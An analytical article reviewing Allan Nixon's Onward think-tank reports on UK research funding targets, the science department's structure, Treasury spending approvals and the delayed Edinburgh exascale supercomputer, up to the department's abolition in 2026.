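# Allan Nixon's proposals at the think tank Onward on UK science, computing and AI policy

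## Who Allan Nixon is and what he worked on at Onward

Allan Nixon is a British policy adviser who became Head of Science and Technology at Onward, a centre-right think tank in Westminster, in April 2023. Over the next eighteen months he and his colleagues published proposals on how the British state funds research, how it buys computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) and how it could open public-sector data to AI developers. He had previously spent about four years in government as a political appointee, and much of his work at Onward concerns the departments, cabinet committees and spending approvals he had seen from within. Onward had published on science and AI before he arrived, and other people wrote several of the reports that came out while he was there.

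### Government, Fujitsu, Onward

Nixon has a law degree from the University of Dundee and a master's in international relations from the International University of Japan. He worked in Parliament and then became a special adviser, a political appointee who advises a minister and is exempt from the impartiality rules that bind civil servants. *Wired for Success* (August 2023), the Onward report he wrote with Dickinson and Bektimirova on reforming central government for science, says he advised the Prime Minister, the Security Minister and, throughout the Covid-19 pandemic, the Health Secretary. His published biographies don't name these ministers or date the postings, so it is hard to connect him with any particular decision.

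After leaving government, Nixon joined the Japanese technology company Fujitsu as Director of Strategic Collaboration at its Centre for Cognitive and Advanced Technologies. While there, he wrote *Why DSIT's success is vital for British power*, about the government's new science department, for the Council on Geostrategy, a British foreign policy think tank. He presumably wrote it in the department's first weeks, since the department was created in February 2023 and UKTN, a technology news outlet, dates his move to Onward to April. He continued to work on the subject at Onward.

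Onward now lists Nixon among its alumni but doesn't say when he left. The last dated item under his name in the programme's newsletter, Onward's *Science Superpower*, is from 14 October 2024. He has since become chief of staff at Phoenix Court, a London venture capital group, but the company's profile of him, Phoenix Court's *Allan Nixon*, has no start date. Phoenix Court runs the LocalGlobe, Latitude and Solar funds, and its investments include a company building infrastructure for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. That commercial interest is relevant to anything he says about AI policy now, but nothing suggests that he had it when he wrote the Onward reports.

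### Onward and its science programme

Neil O'Brien, a Conservative MP, had the idea for Onward and recruited Will Tanner, a former deputy head of Theresa May's Downing Street policy unit, as its first director. The New Statesman interviewed both men before the launch in 2018. It called the group "explicitly aligned to the Conservatives" and noted that, unlike other centre-right think tanks, Onward had not registered as a charity. English charities may campaign on policy but may not support a party. By 2023 Onward described itself as unaffiliated to any party but said it believed in "mainstream conservatism".

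In practice the ties have stayed close. Tanner, a former director of Onward, was deputy chief of staff in Downing Street under Rishi Sunak when Nixon addressed his first proposals to Sunak's government. Michael Gove, whom The Independent expected at the launch when he was environment secretary, now chairs Onward's editorial board. Sir Simon Clarke, a former Conservative cabinet minister, has been director since January 2025. In October 2023 the Science Secretary gave a keynote speech on the future of AI at an event that Onward's *Science Programme* page still lists.

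The programme Nixon took over was called Science Superpower, a phrase the government used from 2021 for its aim of leading in science and technology by 2030. The Wellcome Trust (a large medical research charity), the Perivoli Foundation and the Bill and Melinda Gates Foundation funded the programme. Sir Anthony Finkelstein, a former chief scientific adviser for national security, chaired its ten-member steering committee. The members included the former Conservative science minister Lord Willetts, the former health minister Lord Bethell, the technology entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub, the investor Matt Clifford, the physicist Richard Jones and Sarah Main of the Campaign for Science and Engineering, which lobbies for research.

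This group was well informed, but it also had a stake in the subject. Wellcome funds a great deal of British research and the Campaign for Science and Engineering campaigns for more of it, so both already had reason to favour a report calling for higher research spending. The endorsements at the front of *Wired for Success* should be discounted for a similar reason. Finkelstein, Willetts and Bethell all praise the report, but all three sat on the committee that Nixon and colleagues thank for its "insight and contributions". These ties don't count against the arguments, but they do make the names on the cover weak evidence of outside agreement.

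### Who wrote which report

Matt Burnett ran the programme before Nixon, from March 2022 until 2023, and then moved to the Institute of Physics. Onward names him as lead author of *Rocket Science*, published on 4 August 2022, eight months before Nixon arrived. The paper set out four marks of a science superpower: strong academic foundations, deep knowledge networks, the capacity of firms to absorb new ideas, and high-technology exports. Britain had the first two but was weak on the others. Among other things, Burnett proposed a more assertive government that would steer research money towards national strengths or strategically important gaps, and away from the arm's-length, curiosity-driven model in place since the 1980s. Nixon mostly built on that premise rather than arguing for it.

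*Incentivising innovation* (Burnett, 2022) then covered the tax credits that companies claim for research and development (R&D). Burnett thought the credits were vital to business research but inflated by fraudulent claims. The paper appeared in November 2022, so it is not Nixon's work either.

Shabbir Merali, a former adviser to the Prime Minister, and Ali Merali, then a doctoral student in economics at Yale, wrote *The Generative AI Revolution*, and Onward's deputy director, Adam Hawksbee, edited it. Nixon has no credit on the paper, but readers could easily mistake it for the new head's opening statement because, by Onward's listing, it came out on 3 May 2023, within weeks of his arrival. Its proposals for a state-built language model and a dedicated AI regulator are therefore those of Merali and Merali (2023).

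*Wired for Success*, published in August 2023, is the first report with Nixon's name on it. He wrote it with Anna Dickinson and Anastasia Bektimirova, both senior researchers on his team, and Hawksbee again edited it. Its ten recommendations include a higher national target for research spending and looser Treasury control over the science department. Nixon promoted its argument about AI in *Sunak must make Whitehall fit for purpose if Britain is to compete*, an article for ConservativeHome, a news site for party members. The New Statesman also ran a piece on freeing the department from Treasury rules, and Onward links to it from its *The Research Brief* page.

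A year later, Nixon edited *Venturing Out*, which Dickinson wrote, and he spoke for it publicly when Onward released it on 20 August 2024. *Venturing Out* is about university spin-outs, companies formed to commercialise academic research, and particularly the private investment funds attached to Oxford and Cambridge. Dickinson (2024) reports that capital raised by Oxford's new companies rose by 687% after 2015, the year Oxford's fund began, and Cambridge's by 1,310%. She proposes that government help create four more such funds by matching at least £20 million raised by each university or group of universities, using £88 million redirected from existing grants.

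Oxford and Cambridge would probably have seen some of that growth without a partner fund. Investment in British spin-outs as a whole rose nearly fivefold, from £1.1 billion in 2014 to £5.3 billion in 2021, according to the UK government's response to the *Independent review of university spin out companies*. The two universities account for a large part of that total, though both grew faster than it did. It is also relevant that Dickinson was head of strategy to Baroness Blackwood alongside her job at Onward. Her biography in the previous year's report links that role to Oxford University Innovation, the office that commercialises Oxford's research.

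*Future Frontiers*, which Nixon wrote with Bektimirova, followed three days later, on 23 August 2024. Bektimirova had by then moved to another think tank, The Entrepreneurs Network, whose *Whether Fronts* newsletter gives the clearest statement of authorship, calling it "Allan Nixon's and Anastasia's report". The two had tried out much of the material in Onward's newsletter that April and May, one technology at a time. They argue that Britain spreads its money too thinly. Onward's summary of *Future Frontiers* gives the example of a £70 million quantum technology package split between 38 projects, and contrasts the country's 5% share of the world's R&D with its 2.6% share of output from research-intensive industries. Nixon and Bektimirova want the state to pick niches, pay for shared facilities and then get out of the way of private firms. The first of their nine recommendations is a "British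 Library for Data", which would make public datasets usable for AI.

Two more reports are less closely connected to Nixon. Onward lists him as the contributor for *Igniting Innovation*, which the Conservative MP Andrew Griffith quoted, but that label does not establish who wrote the text. Onward produced *Capital Issues*, on why technology companies avoid the London stock market, with the Tony Blair Institute, the former Labour prime minister's think tank. Nixon's name is on the newsletter post announcing it, but Onward's page for the report quotes his colleague Zachary Spiro. It seems safer to leave both reports out of any account of Nixon's own views.

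By then Labour had come to power in the July 2024 election. Nixon had not expected a change of government to matter much for his subject. In March that year he told UKTN's podcast *Rewiring Whitehall for UK tech success* (2024) that the two main parties were "fairly aligned" on technology policy, and that the real problem was the "chopping and changing" of science plans, which left businesses unable to plan. Onward now files its whole science programme under "Archive".

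### Whitehall in the spring of 2023

Nixon arrived at Onward while the government was reorganising its departments. On 6 February 2023 Sunak had created the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which lasted until July 2026. Until then, the business department had been responsible for science, and the department for culture, media and sport for digital policy. About 935 officials moved to DSIT from the first, 800 from the second and 20 from the Cabinet Office. For the first time one cabinet minister, Michelle Donelan, controlled most of the money and powers that affect science. The main exception was universities, which stayed with the Department for Education. Nixon and his colleagues saw the change as a sign of real commitment, because an election was approaching and rearranging departments wins a prime minister few votes.

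In March Donelan published the Science and Technology Framework, a plan for 2030 with ten strands, including skills, procurement and regulation, each with a lead department responsible for it. Its list of five priority technologies in which Britain would seek "strategic advantage" drew the most attention: AI, quantum technologies, engineering biology (the design of organisms and biological materials for practical use), semiconductors and future telecommunications. Ministers cited eight general criteria for the choice but, as Nixon and colleagues pointed out, did not show how the criteria led to these five.

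Funding for the five technologies varied widely. Quantum had a strategy backed by £2.5 billion over ten years, semiconductors had up to £1 billion over a decade, and engineering biology still had no plan that August. In 2025 the Labour UK government kept all five in its list of six frontier technologies, adding cyber security and renaming telecoms "advanced connectivity". A year earlier Nixon and Bektimirova had advised dropping telecoms, arguing that British firms had invested less in telecoms research over twelve years than Samsung did in 2023 alone.

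Most research grants were awarded by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) rather than by DSIT itself. UKRI is a public body that funds universities, institutes and companies, largely through research councils that each cover a group of disciplines. The UK government put UKRI's budget for 2024/25 at £8.9 billion, less than half of the £20 billion of public spending on R&D. The science minister therefore oversaw UKRI's grants only indirectly.

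The National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet committee of senior ministers chaired by the Prime Minister, was supposed to coordinate the rest of government. It could make decisions binding on all departments, much as the National Security Council does in its own field. The Framework said the NSTC was meeting monthly, but officials told Nixon and his colleagues that it had met only sporadically. This testimony is anonymous and comes without a count of meetings, but Nixon, as a former Downing Street adviser, is fairly well placed to collect it.

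The government put an initial £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large, adaptable AI models that underlie systems such as ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur, led it and reported directly to the Prime Minister's office.

The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, sets each department's budget and has a say in how the department spends it. A department can approve projects itself up to a set limit. The Treasury must agree to any project that exceeds that limit or involves a new kind of spending, and officials must first write a business case following the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects. The case has five parts, covering strategy, economics, commercial terms, finance and management.

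Nixon objected to using the government's standard business case process to buy things that go out of date while the paperwork is under way. The process exists to stop ministers wasting money, and few people would object to it for a road or a hospital. In the March 2023 Budget, the Chancellor promised £900 million for an exascale computer (one capable of at least 10^18 arithmetic operations a second) and dedicated computing capacity for AI research. By August, the purchase was set to go through the same process as any other tender, which Nixon and colleagues expected to add years to a job that "should take months, if not weeks".

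## The 2023 plan for research funding and the science department

DSIT was six months old when *Wired for Success* came out on 1 August 2023. Nixon and his colleagues thought the new department was a good idea that the government had left half finished, and they judged its progress by four tests. "Centrality" means that science has the Prime Minister's attention, enough money, long-term thinking and urgency. "Choices" means accepting trade-offs, since a middle-sized country can't back every technology. "Coordination" means that departments, regulators and research funders work towards the same ends. "Consistency" means that ministers, plans and institutions stay in place long enough for businesses and researchers to rely on them.

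The paper called the quantum strategy "exemplary" because it had deadlines and measurable goals. It calculated that the semiconductor strategy offered between a fifth and a sixth of what the United States and the European Union were spending, after adjusting for the size of each economy. The longer record on consistency was poor. The paper counted 15 changes of science minister since 2006, an average tenure of about 1.2 years, and four different growth strategies between 2015 and 2021.

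Four of the ten recommendations come under centrality, one under choices, five under coordination and none under consistency. Nixon and colleagues say that the reforms need cross-party support and to be firmly established in Whitehall, but they propose no way to achieve either, an omission that looks more serious after July 2026.

The only recommendation on choices was to update the government's 2021 Innovation Strategy and fund its "innovation missions", programmes that use several technologies to reach a measurable outcome. Ministers had promised the missions in 2021 but had given them no specific funding two years later. Two of the centrality proposals, a technology forecasting unit and an exemption from Treasury spending controls, mattered most for computing and AI. The others concerned research money and who controls it.

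### The 3.5% target

R&D intensity is a country's total public and private spending on research and development as a share of GDP. In 2023 the government's target was 2.4% by 2027. Ministers had chosen that figure because it was the 2015 average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The target seemed ambitious at the time because British spending had been around 1.7% for a decade, according to King's College London's *The road to 2.4 per cent*.

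In late 2022 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) revised its estimates of business research upwards by about £16 billion a year, as Research Professional News' *Minister deems 2.4 per cent GDP target already surpassed* reported. Using the new method, the government thought research spending had been between 2.9% and 3.0% of GDP in 2020. The revision meant that Britain had apparently already passed its 2.4% target, and the science minister, George Freeman, promised a new one.

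Nixon and colleagues proposed that Britain spend 3.5% of GDP on R&D by 2035, which they thought would put it in the OECD's top five. Their comparison probably makes the country look further behind than it was. They say it sat outside the OECD's top ten, but one of the ten places above it on their chart is Taiwan, which isn't a member. They also give the OECD average as 2.9% to 3.0%, whereas *UK R&D spending rises to £79.4bn in 2024 but recovery remains fragile*, published by NCUB, a body that links universities with business, gives it as 2.72%. They quote the same 2.9% to 3.0% range for Britain in 2020, so the OECD figure may be a slip.

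The plan's cost estimate starts from a forecast that GDP would reach £2.8 trillion in 2035. Spending 3.5% of that on R&D would come to £98 billion, which the plan rounds to £100 billion. Reaching that level would require R&D spending to grow by about 3% a year. But the forecast dates from 2014, and the economy has already outgrown it in cash terms. ONS's *Gross domestic expenditure on research and development, UK* (2026) puts R&D spending at £79.4 billion in 2024, or 2.71% of GDP, which implies a GDP of about £2.93 trillion. The forecast presumably left out inflation, in which case the £100 billion was not a cash figure for 2035.

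Raising R&D from 2.71% to 3.5% of GDP in eleven years requires it to grow about 2.4% a year faster than GDP. If GDP grew by 3.5% a year in cash terms, R&D would need to grow by nearly 6% a year and would reach about £150 billion in 2035. Between 2022 and 2024, R&D grew by about 5% a year in cash terms but still slipped from 2.73% to 2.71% of GDP, according to CaSE's *Overall R&D investment increased in cash and real terms in 2024*. Business research, which is most of the total, grew by 4.3% in 2025 to £57 billion, according to Business Quarter's *UK business R&D spending reaches £57bn* (2026).

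Ministers control only part of the country's R&D spending. Businesses carried out 70% of British R&D in 2024, and the public R&D budget of about £20 billion was equal to roughly a quarter of the total. Reaching 3.5% of GDP that year would have taken another £23 billion, so a government relying on its own money would have had to more than double its budget. Nixon and colleagues wanted most of the increase to come from companies. *The R&D investment challenge*, from the centre-left think tank IPPR, cites evidence that public research draws in private spending, particularly when it has a defined mission. Even if every extra public pound had attracted a private one, the Treasury would have needed to find over £11 billion more a year.

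A target like this is therefore mostly a public promise. The science secretary can use it in arguments with the Treasury, and it may reassure companies deciding where to put a laboratory. It can also mislead, because the ratio of research spending to GDP rises when GDP falls. Britain's recent peak came in 2020, when the pandemic had shrunk the economy. Nixon and colleagues took the 3.5% figure from an international league table, without estimating what the extra research would be worth. A target for public spending alone would have sounded less impressive, but ministers would have been directly responsible for meeting it.

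It is unclear whether any GDP target has formally replaced the old one. Business lobbyists have continued to argue for a similar one. City AM's *Liz Kendall bets £55bn to close UK innovation gap*, about the research settlement that Kendall defended as Labour's science secretary, reports that the CBI, the employers' group, has called for 3.4% by 2030. Defence is now putting pressure on public money. The October 2026 Budget cut departments' capital budgets, which include R&D in the national accounts, by 1% on top of a 1% cut that the government had already planned. Coe (2026), in *The Budget*, puts the combined reduction at 2% in each of the three financial years to 2030.

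### Universities and the rest of Whitehall

Nixon and colleagues wanted to move universities from the Department for Education to DSIT, which was already responsible for much of their research funding. They quote Lord Willetts, a former science minister, who called the split "very dysfunctional". Lord Johnson, another former science minister, wrote in his endorsement that the education department treated universities "like failing secondary schools". Nixon and colleagues also point out that universities spend £4.3 billion more on research than they receive for it, and that international students' fees help to fill the gap.

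Their evidence on commercialisation is that 21,162 active companies and social enterprises have university roots and employ over 100,000 people. (They put the combined turnover of these firms at just over £15 million, or about £700 each, so they presumably meant £15 billion.) All this is good evidence that universities matter to innovation, but weaker evidence about which department should be responsible for them. The £4.3 billion gap would be the same size under any minister, and moving universities would create a new boundary between them and the colleges and apprenticeships left behind. The better argument for the move is that research and teaching share buildings, staff and bank accounts, so one minister ought to see how a decision about fees affects laboratories.

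No prime minister has acted on the proposal to move higher education out of the education department. It stayed there when Lucy Powell became education secretary in July 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Lucy Powell named education secretary as science department axed* (2026). The publication's editor called the continuing split "far from satisfactory" in *Editor's note* (2026).

In a second proposal, Nixon and colleagues wanted to transfer final approval of other departments' research spending from Treasury ministers to the science secretary, with Treasury officials still advising. The old business department's share of the 2024/25 government R&D budget was about 70%, and most of that passed to DSIT. The other 30% belonged to departments such as defence and health. Freeman had set up an informal forum to coordinate this spending, but it couldn't make decisions. Nixon and colleagues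 gave the examples of defence research on quantum technologies and AI, and the biomedical work of Genomics England, a company owned by the health department.

This might well have exposed duplication. It would also have let the science secretary veto a defence project for which the defence secretary answers to Parliament, and the authors don't explain how to settle such a dispute. The government has since moved some way in the opposite direction, announcing in October 2026 that local leaders would receive dedicated R&D funding for the first time (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister to hand regions innovation funding to build world-leading industries*, 2026).

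Liz Truss had moved to disband the NSTC, the Prime Minister's science committee, in September 2022, and under Sunak it met less often than promised. Nixon and colleagues wanted an official at permanent secretary level, the top grade of the civil service, to set its agenda and follow up with departments after meetings. They modelled the role on the National Security Adviser, a post created in 2010 alongside the National Security Council, and suggested using the vacant post of National Technology Adviser. A senior official could have prepared better meetings, but could have done little about the shortage they describe, which was largely of the Prime Minister's time.

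### Laboratories, grants and regulators

Oxford and Cambridge were short of nearly 2 million square feet of laboratory space, according to figures that Nixon and his colleagues took from Bidwells, a property consultancy. Greater Boston was due to add 14.4 million square feet by the end of 2024. Bidwells has an interest in new laboratories, but ministers took the shortage seriously enough that they were already consulting on planning changes. Nixon and his colleagues wanted to add science buildings to the regime for Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects (NSIPs), under which a government minister, rather than the local council, approves a scheme.

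They say that science "is not included in the NSIP regime", which is wrong or at least too strong. The regime was extended to large business and commercial schemes in 2013, according to the government's 2023 action plan, *Nationally Significant Infrastructure*, which they cite for its figures on approval times. When Labour consulted on adding laboratories, battery "gigafactories" and data centres, the law firm Pinsent Masons argued that developers of all three could already ask to use the regime.

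Ministers later accepted this for laboratories, confirming in an October 2025 statement (UK Parliament, *National Infrastructure Planning*, 2025) that developers of large laboratories could apply under the existing 2013 regulations, which cover "research and development of products or processes". Only data centres needed new rules. Nixon and colleagues presumably had in mind an automatic category, whereas the existing route depends on a request and a minister's agreement. Even so, Labour mainly clarified the existing rules for laboratories.

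Onward takes some credit for this on its press page, which links to a government web page under a headline saying that the government was pushing Onward's recommendation to bring science infrastructure into the regime. Labour announced its plans in December 2024, but in September 2025 the planning minister, Pennycook (2025), said in *Infrastructure* that no laboratory had yet opted in. One reason may be how long approval takes on the fast track. By the report's figures, the average time had risen from 2.6 years to four, so a developer with a cooperative local council would have little reason to use it.

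Grant decisions were slow too, and much slower in some fields than others. Between April 2021 and March 2022, the Economic and Social Research Council took an average of 76 days to decide on an application, the Science and Technology Facilities Council 132 and the Medical Research Council 230. Decisions under the Future Leaders Fellowships scheme took 395 days on average. Nixon and colleagues asked for a review by the end of 2023 that would consider standard forms, a short first-stage application and awarding some high-risk grants by lottery.

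The averages don't show how much of the wait was avoidable. A clinical study may need more checking than a social survey, and the fastest schemes included emergency Covid-19 calls. The paper also cites work by the economist Wei Yang Tham, who found that laboratories expecting a funding delay or interruption cut their monthly spending by 26% on average. That is a good reason to avoid gaps between grants, but it is limited evidence of the harm from a slow decision on a new project. A short first stage would spare unsuccessful applicants a lot of work, but it could lengthen the process for those who get through.

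Bureaucracy was still drawing complaints in 2026. Salmon (2026) writes in *Chris McDonald sets out the government's innovation priorities* that McDonald, who became science minister that summer, was "unexpectedly candid" about it in a speech on UKRI and universities.

The last coordination proposal dealt with regulators. In 2019 a House of Lords committee had counted at least thirteen bodies with some responsibility for online regulation. Regulators set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020. By 2023 it had four members, covering data protection, communications, competition and finance, but it was voluntary and had no power over them. Nixon and his colleagues wanted a law that would make the forum answerable to Parliament and let it direct regulators on shared issues. They also suggested adding the Children's Commissioner, the Advertising Standards Authority and the Gambling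 Commission. A company facing contradictory demands from two regulators would probably welcome the proposal. But a forum with the power to direct regulators might become one more regulator, and Nixon and his colleagues don't say what should happen when its instructions conflict with a member's own legal duties.

### How people received the report

The proposals were well received. Times Higher Education's *Commit to spending 3.5 per cent of GDP on research, UK urged* (2023) led with the spending target and the support of ten former science and technology ministers. All ten had served in Conservative-led governments, so their support was poor evidence of the cross-party consensus the authors said they wanted before an election. Dickinson also worked for one of the ten, Baroness Blackwood. The praise varied in warmth, and Matt Hancock, the former digital secretary, only called the recommendations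 "thought-provoking".

The sharpest criticism came from the New Statesman, which asked why the science department should escape Treasury controls when other ministries "would kill to get those kinds of freedoms". It cited transport projects stuck in years of wrangling and the health service's neglected capital budget. The objection is fair, because if Treasury approval delays good projects everywhere, that is a reason to change the Treasury. Nixon and colleagues answer it only in part, by arguing that delay is particularly damaging in a fast-moving field and that the Treasury had no science or engineering specialists in 2020.

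### The abolition of DSIT

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and the same day abolished DSIT, which had existed for less than three and a half years. Science, innovation and UKRI went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) under Jonathan Reynolds. Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds government websites and online services, went to the culture department. AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the centre of government.

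In its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the government reasons that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", so they belong with the departments responsible for industry, culture and public services. BIST would support companies from the original research through to expansion, with closer links to the state's investment bodies. A Labour source had told the Financial Times that DSIT was not "firing on all cylinders", according to Electronic Specifier's *Andy Burnham scraps DSIT in department shakeup*.

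Anonymous sources in City AM's *'Phenomenal waste of time'* traced the idea to the Cabinet Office, which had lost its digital teams to DSIT in 2024. Ben Johnson, a former DSIT adviser, said officials at the centre of government had resented the loss. But the digital service went to the culture department, so the Cabinet Office didn't get back everything it had given up.

Heloise Dunlop sets out the main objections in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. Reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new IT, pay alignment and lost productivity, and DSIT had only just recovered from its own creation. Science, digital services and AI had been in one department, and ministers would now have to balance them against other work in departments with wider briefs. Dunlop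 accepts that DSIT struggled for influence at first, but thinks Burnham should have given it more backing. She calls the decision an example of "government short-termism".

Others were pleased, even George Freeman, who had promoted DSIT in 2023 as a "New Model Department" and whose talk of "agility and pace" runs through *Wired for Success*. In Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to 'fundamental policy redesign'* (2026), he said the department had become too absorbed in AI and that research should run through the whole economy. Greg Clark, another former Conservative science minister, also approved and said he would add universities to the new department. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, saw merit in the idea but worried about fragmented policy. Times Higher Education's *'Vital issues' being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026) reported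 her letter complaining that the government still hadn't published ministers' responsibilities two weeks after the announcement.

Abolishing DSIT clearly fails the 2023 report's test of consistency. Nixon and colleagues had asked for continuity in people, plans and institutions, and had said that DSIT "should now be given the chance to deliver and embed". The department lasted about half as long as either of the two business departments that had previously held the science brief. Liz Kendall and her science minister, Patrick Vallance, also left government, midway through Vallance's reforms to research funding. McDonald has promised to build on that work, which may limit the damage.

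The arguments about coordination are more evenly balanced. Nixon and colleagues had warned that separating science from the business department could cause problems, and they wanted innovation at the centre of industrial strategy. BIST partly achieves that, but it cuts science off from digital government and most AI policy, and it leaves the old division over universities in place. Their own plan to move universities would have meant another reorganisation within months of the first, with some of the same drawbacks that Dunlop describes. They presumably thought the benefits outweighed those drawbacks, and Burnham's ministers could say the same about BIST.

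The ten recommendations probably wouldn't have saved DSIT even if Sunak had adopted them all. A prime minister can break up a department without a new Act of Parliament, and a larger research budget or a stronger NSTC wouldn't have changed that. UKRI, by contrast, which Parliament established by law, moved to BIST intact.

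## Computing capacity and frontier AI

Nixon and his colleagues' main example of Whitehall slowness was the purchase of the exascale computer. In March 2023 the Future of Compute Review, which the Cambridge professor Zoubin Ghahramani wrote for the government, found that British AI researchers immediately needed much more compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models and to run scientific simulations. That month's Budget promised £900 million for the exascale computer and the AI Research Resource, a pool of computing capacity for AI researchers. Nixon and his colleagues accepted the need and the sum, but complained about the approvals still to come.

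They were right about the procedure. The Budget offered the money "subject to the usual business case processes", according to SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget* (2023), a summary for technology lawyers.

### Thirteen approvals

Nixon and colleagues rely on Lord Willetts for their account of those processes. He says that a separate official, or "key-holder", guards each of the five parts of a Green Book business case, and that these officials often want further detail and reassurance. The process can take well over a year. One senior official told him that getting from idea to execution took over two and a half years and 13 approvals.

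This is thin evidence for a large reform, because it is one unnamed official's estimate, relayed by a former minister who sat on Onward's steering committee. Nixon and colleagues also don't separate Treasury approvals from those that a department or funding body requires for its own reasons. Exempting DSIT from Treasury sign-off would remove only the Treasury approvals.

The argument that delay does more harm in computing than elsewhere is stronger. Liz Kendall, who was science secretary until July 2026, writes in *24 Months* that the compute used to train frontier models has grown four to five times every year for over a decade. At that rate, a machine that arrives two and a half years late is 32 to 56 times smaller relative to the largest training runs than if it had arrived on time. Better chips for the same money partly make up for the delay. A machine that arrived on time would fall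 behind just as fast, so quick approval of a single purchase wouldn't keep Britain near the frontier for long. Staying there would take a regular budget for replacements, which the report doesn't propose.

Nixon and colleagues wanted the science secretary, rather than the Treasury, to give final approval to DSIT's major projects and to any "novel" spending. DSIT had seven major projects at the time, ranging from carbon storage research to digital infrastructure. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which advised departments on large schemes, would continue to support these projects. Specialists, some seconded from outside government, would replace Treasury generalists in judging value for money.

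Agencies such as UKRI and the UK Space Agency would submit one business case for their whole programme instead of one for each project. The government had already done this for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research. Nixon and colleagues compare ARIA to a venture capital fund, which makes many investments and expects only some to succeed. This is a good argument for research grants, but it doesn't apply well to an exascale computer, because no other investments would make up for a £900 million machine that turned out to be a mistake.

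### The Treasury's side

Nixon and colleagues acknowledge the case for the controls. The Treasury tightened its control over other departments in the 1980s, under Margaret Thatcher, which limited ministers' ability to impose costs on taxpayers. It also applies one standard of value for money across government. But they cite a 2018 survey in which only 42% of civil servants who dealt with the Treasury's spending teams agreed that the Treasury considered the long-term impact of funding decisions. They contrast the Treasury's lack of science and engineering specialists with the business department, which had just under 1,000 in 2020. They also quote Stian Westlake's criticism of "government by accountant", though he is another member of Onward's steering committee.

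The Treasury could make a better case than the one Onward gives it. Under Onward's plan, the minister who wants a supercomputer would decide whether it was worth buying, advised by experts who might well be among its prospective users. Experts can judge whether a machine will work, but they are not obviously better than generalists at deciding whether the same money would do more good in hospitals.

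The government was also moving towards tighter Treasury control of spending. New Statesman's *Why the science department should be exempt from Treasury rules* (2023) cited a report that the Treasury had begun signing off the levelling-up department's entire capital budget. It also raised the objection that every ministry would like the same exemption.

Nixon kept making this argument after his ConservativeHome article, *Sunak must make Whitehall fit for purpose*. In a speech at Onward in October 2023, Michelle Donelan, then science secretary, praised *Wired for Success* for giving "insights into DSIT that illumined Whitehall", but she didn't mention Treasury approvals or compute. In March 2024 Nixon told UKTN that both DSIT and the Treasury still needed to change their spending processes so that investment could keep pace with the technology sector, particularly in computing infrastructure.

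The government came closest to agreeing with Nixon under Labour. In August 2024 the Chief Secretary to the Treasury commissioned a review of digital spending across government. The resulting *Performance Review of Digital Spend* (2025) found the existing processes "overly complex for many digital initiatives and experimental technologies" and said they delayed decisions. This supports Nixon's diagnosis more than his remedy. Changing the rules for a type of spending in every department would also address the New Statesman's objection, which a special exemption for DSIT would not.

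### Two larger plans from 2023

In June 2023 Tony Blair and William Hague, former leaders of the Labour and Conservative parties, put their names to a joint report on AI that proposed much more than faster paperwork. *A New National Purpose* (Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues, 2023) called for ten times the planned amount of compute and for an exascale computer within a year rather than by 2026. The tenfold increase was less extravagant than it sounds, since on Kendall's figures compute at the frontier grows that much in about a year and a half. The one-year deadline, however, was extremely ambitious because the UK had not yet begun to buy the machine.

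A month earlier, Shabbir and Ali Merali had proposed in their paper for Onward that the state build its own language model, a "Great British GPT". The Guardian had already described the £900 million supercomputer project as part of a bid to build a "BritGPT", in a headline that Nixon and colleagues cite.

The three proposals deal with different shortages. The Meralis wanted a British model, Macon-Cooney and colleagues wanted more hardware, and Nixon and colleagues wanted to speed up the government's existing plan. This last proposal was the cheapest and probably the easiest to carry out, but it also depended most on the government following through on what it had said about funding.

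### Edinburgh, cancelled and revived

The exascale computer was to go to the University of Edinburgh, which spent £31 million on a building for it. In August 2024, a month after winning the election, Labour shelved the £800 million machine along with £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Times Higher Education's *Edinburgh supercomputer cancellation science's HS2 moment* reported that the computer would have been 50 times faster than any in Britain. The government blamed "unfunded commitments" it had inherited.

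The second reason, which an official gave the Financial Times and The Herald's *Edinburgh Uni supercomputer made little strategic sense* repeated, was that the project focused too much on "traditional computing projects such as scientific simulations" and not enough on AI. Scientists replied in Times Higher Education's *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* that both uses need the same graphics processors (GPUs), and that some simulations already run on more than 40,000 of them. They also admitted that most British researchers still relied on relatively few. They were right about the hardware, but the official may have been thinking of who would get time on the machine. *Wired for Success* barely covers that question and treats the exascale computer and the AI facility more or less as one purchase.

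Peter Kyle, Kendall's predecessor, told MPs that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the Conservatives had never allocated funds to it, according to Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024). The Conservatives have repeatedly denied this, and Villegas (2025) reported in *Funding for Edinburgh's supercomputer 'never existed', says technology secretary* that the parties were still arguing about it the following May. Both sides may have a point. The Chancellor had announced the money in 2023, but a Budget announcement that is subject to a business case does not put money in a department's accounts.

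If Kyle was right, the obstacle was a lack of money rather than the need for Treasury approval, which Nixon had identified. A science secretary with full power to approve a computer still couldn't buy one unless the Treasury budgeted for it. But if the department had signed a contract in 2023, Labour would have found the project much harder to cancel. Nixon's reaction is unclear. Onward lists an article in The Times headed "Scrapping this tech project is not so super", but doesn't show who wrote it.

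The government changed its mind in June 2025, when Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor, committed up to £750 million to a new national supercomputer at Edinburgh (Times Higher Education's *Chancellor restores £750 million fund for Edinburgh supercomputer* (2025)). The trade body techUK welcomed the money, but said in *Spending Review 2025* (2025) that some in the industry were "puzzled by the drawn-out timescales".

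Bidding opened only at the end of July 2026, over 13 months after Reeves's announcement. According to the newsletter of the university's supercomputing centre (EPCC 2026), the winner should be known in early 2027 and the service should start in the first quarter of 2028. That would be nearly five years after the original Budget promise. It would also be more than two and a half years after Reeves's announcement in June 2025, which is close to the figure that Willetts's official gave.

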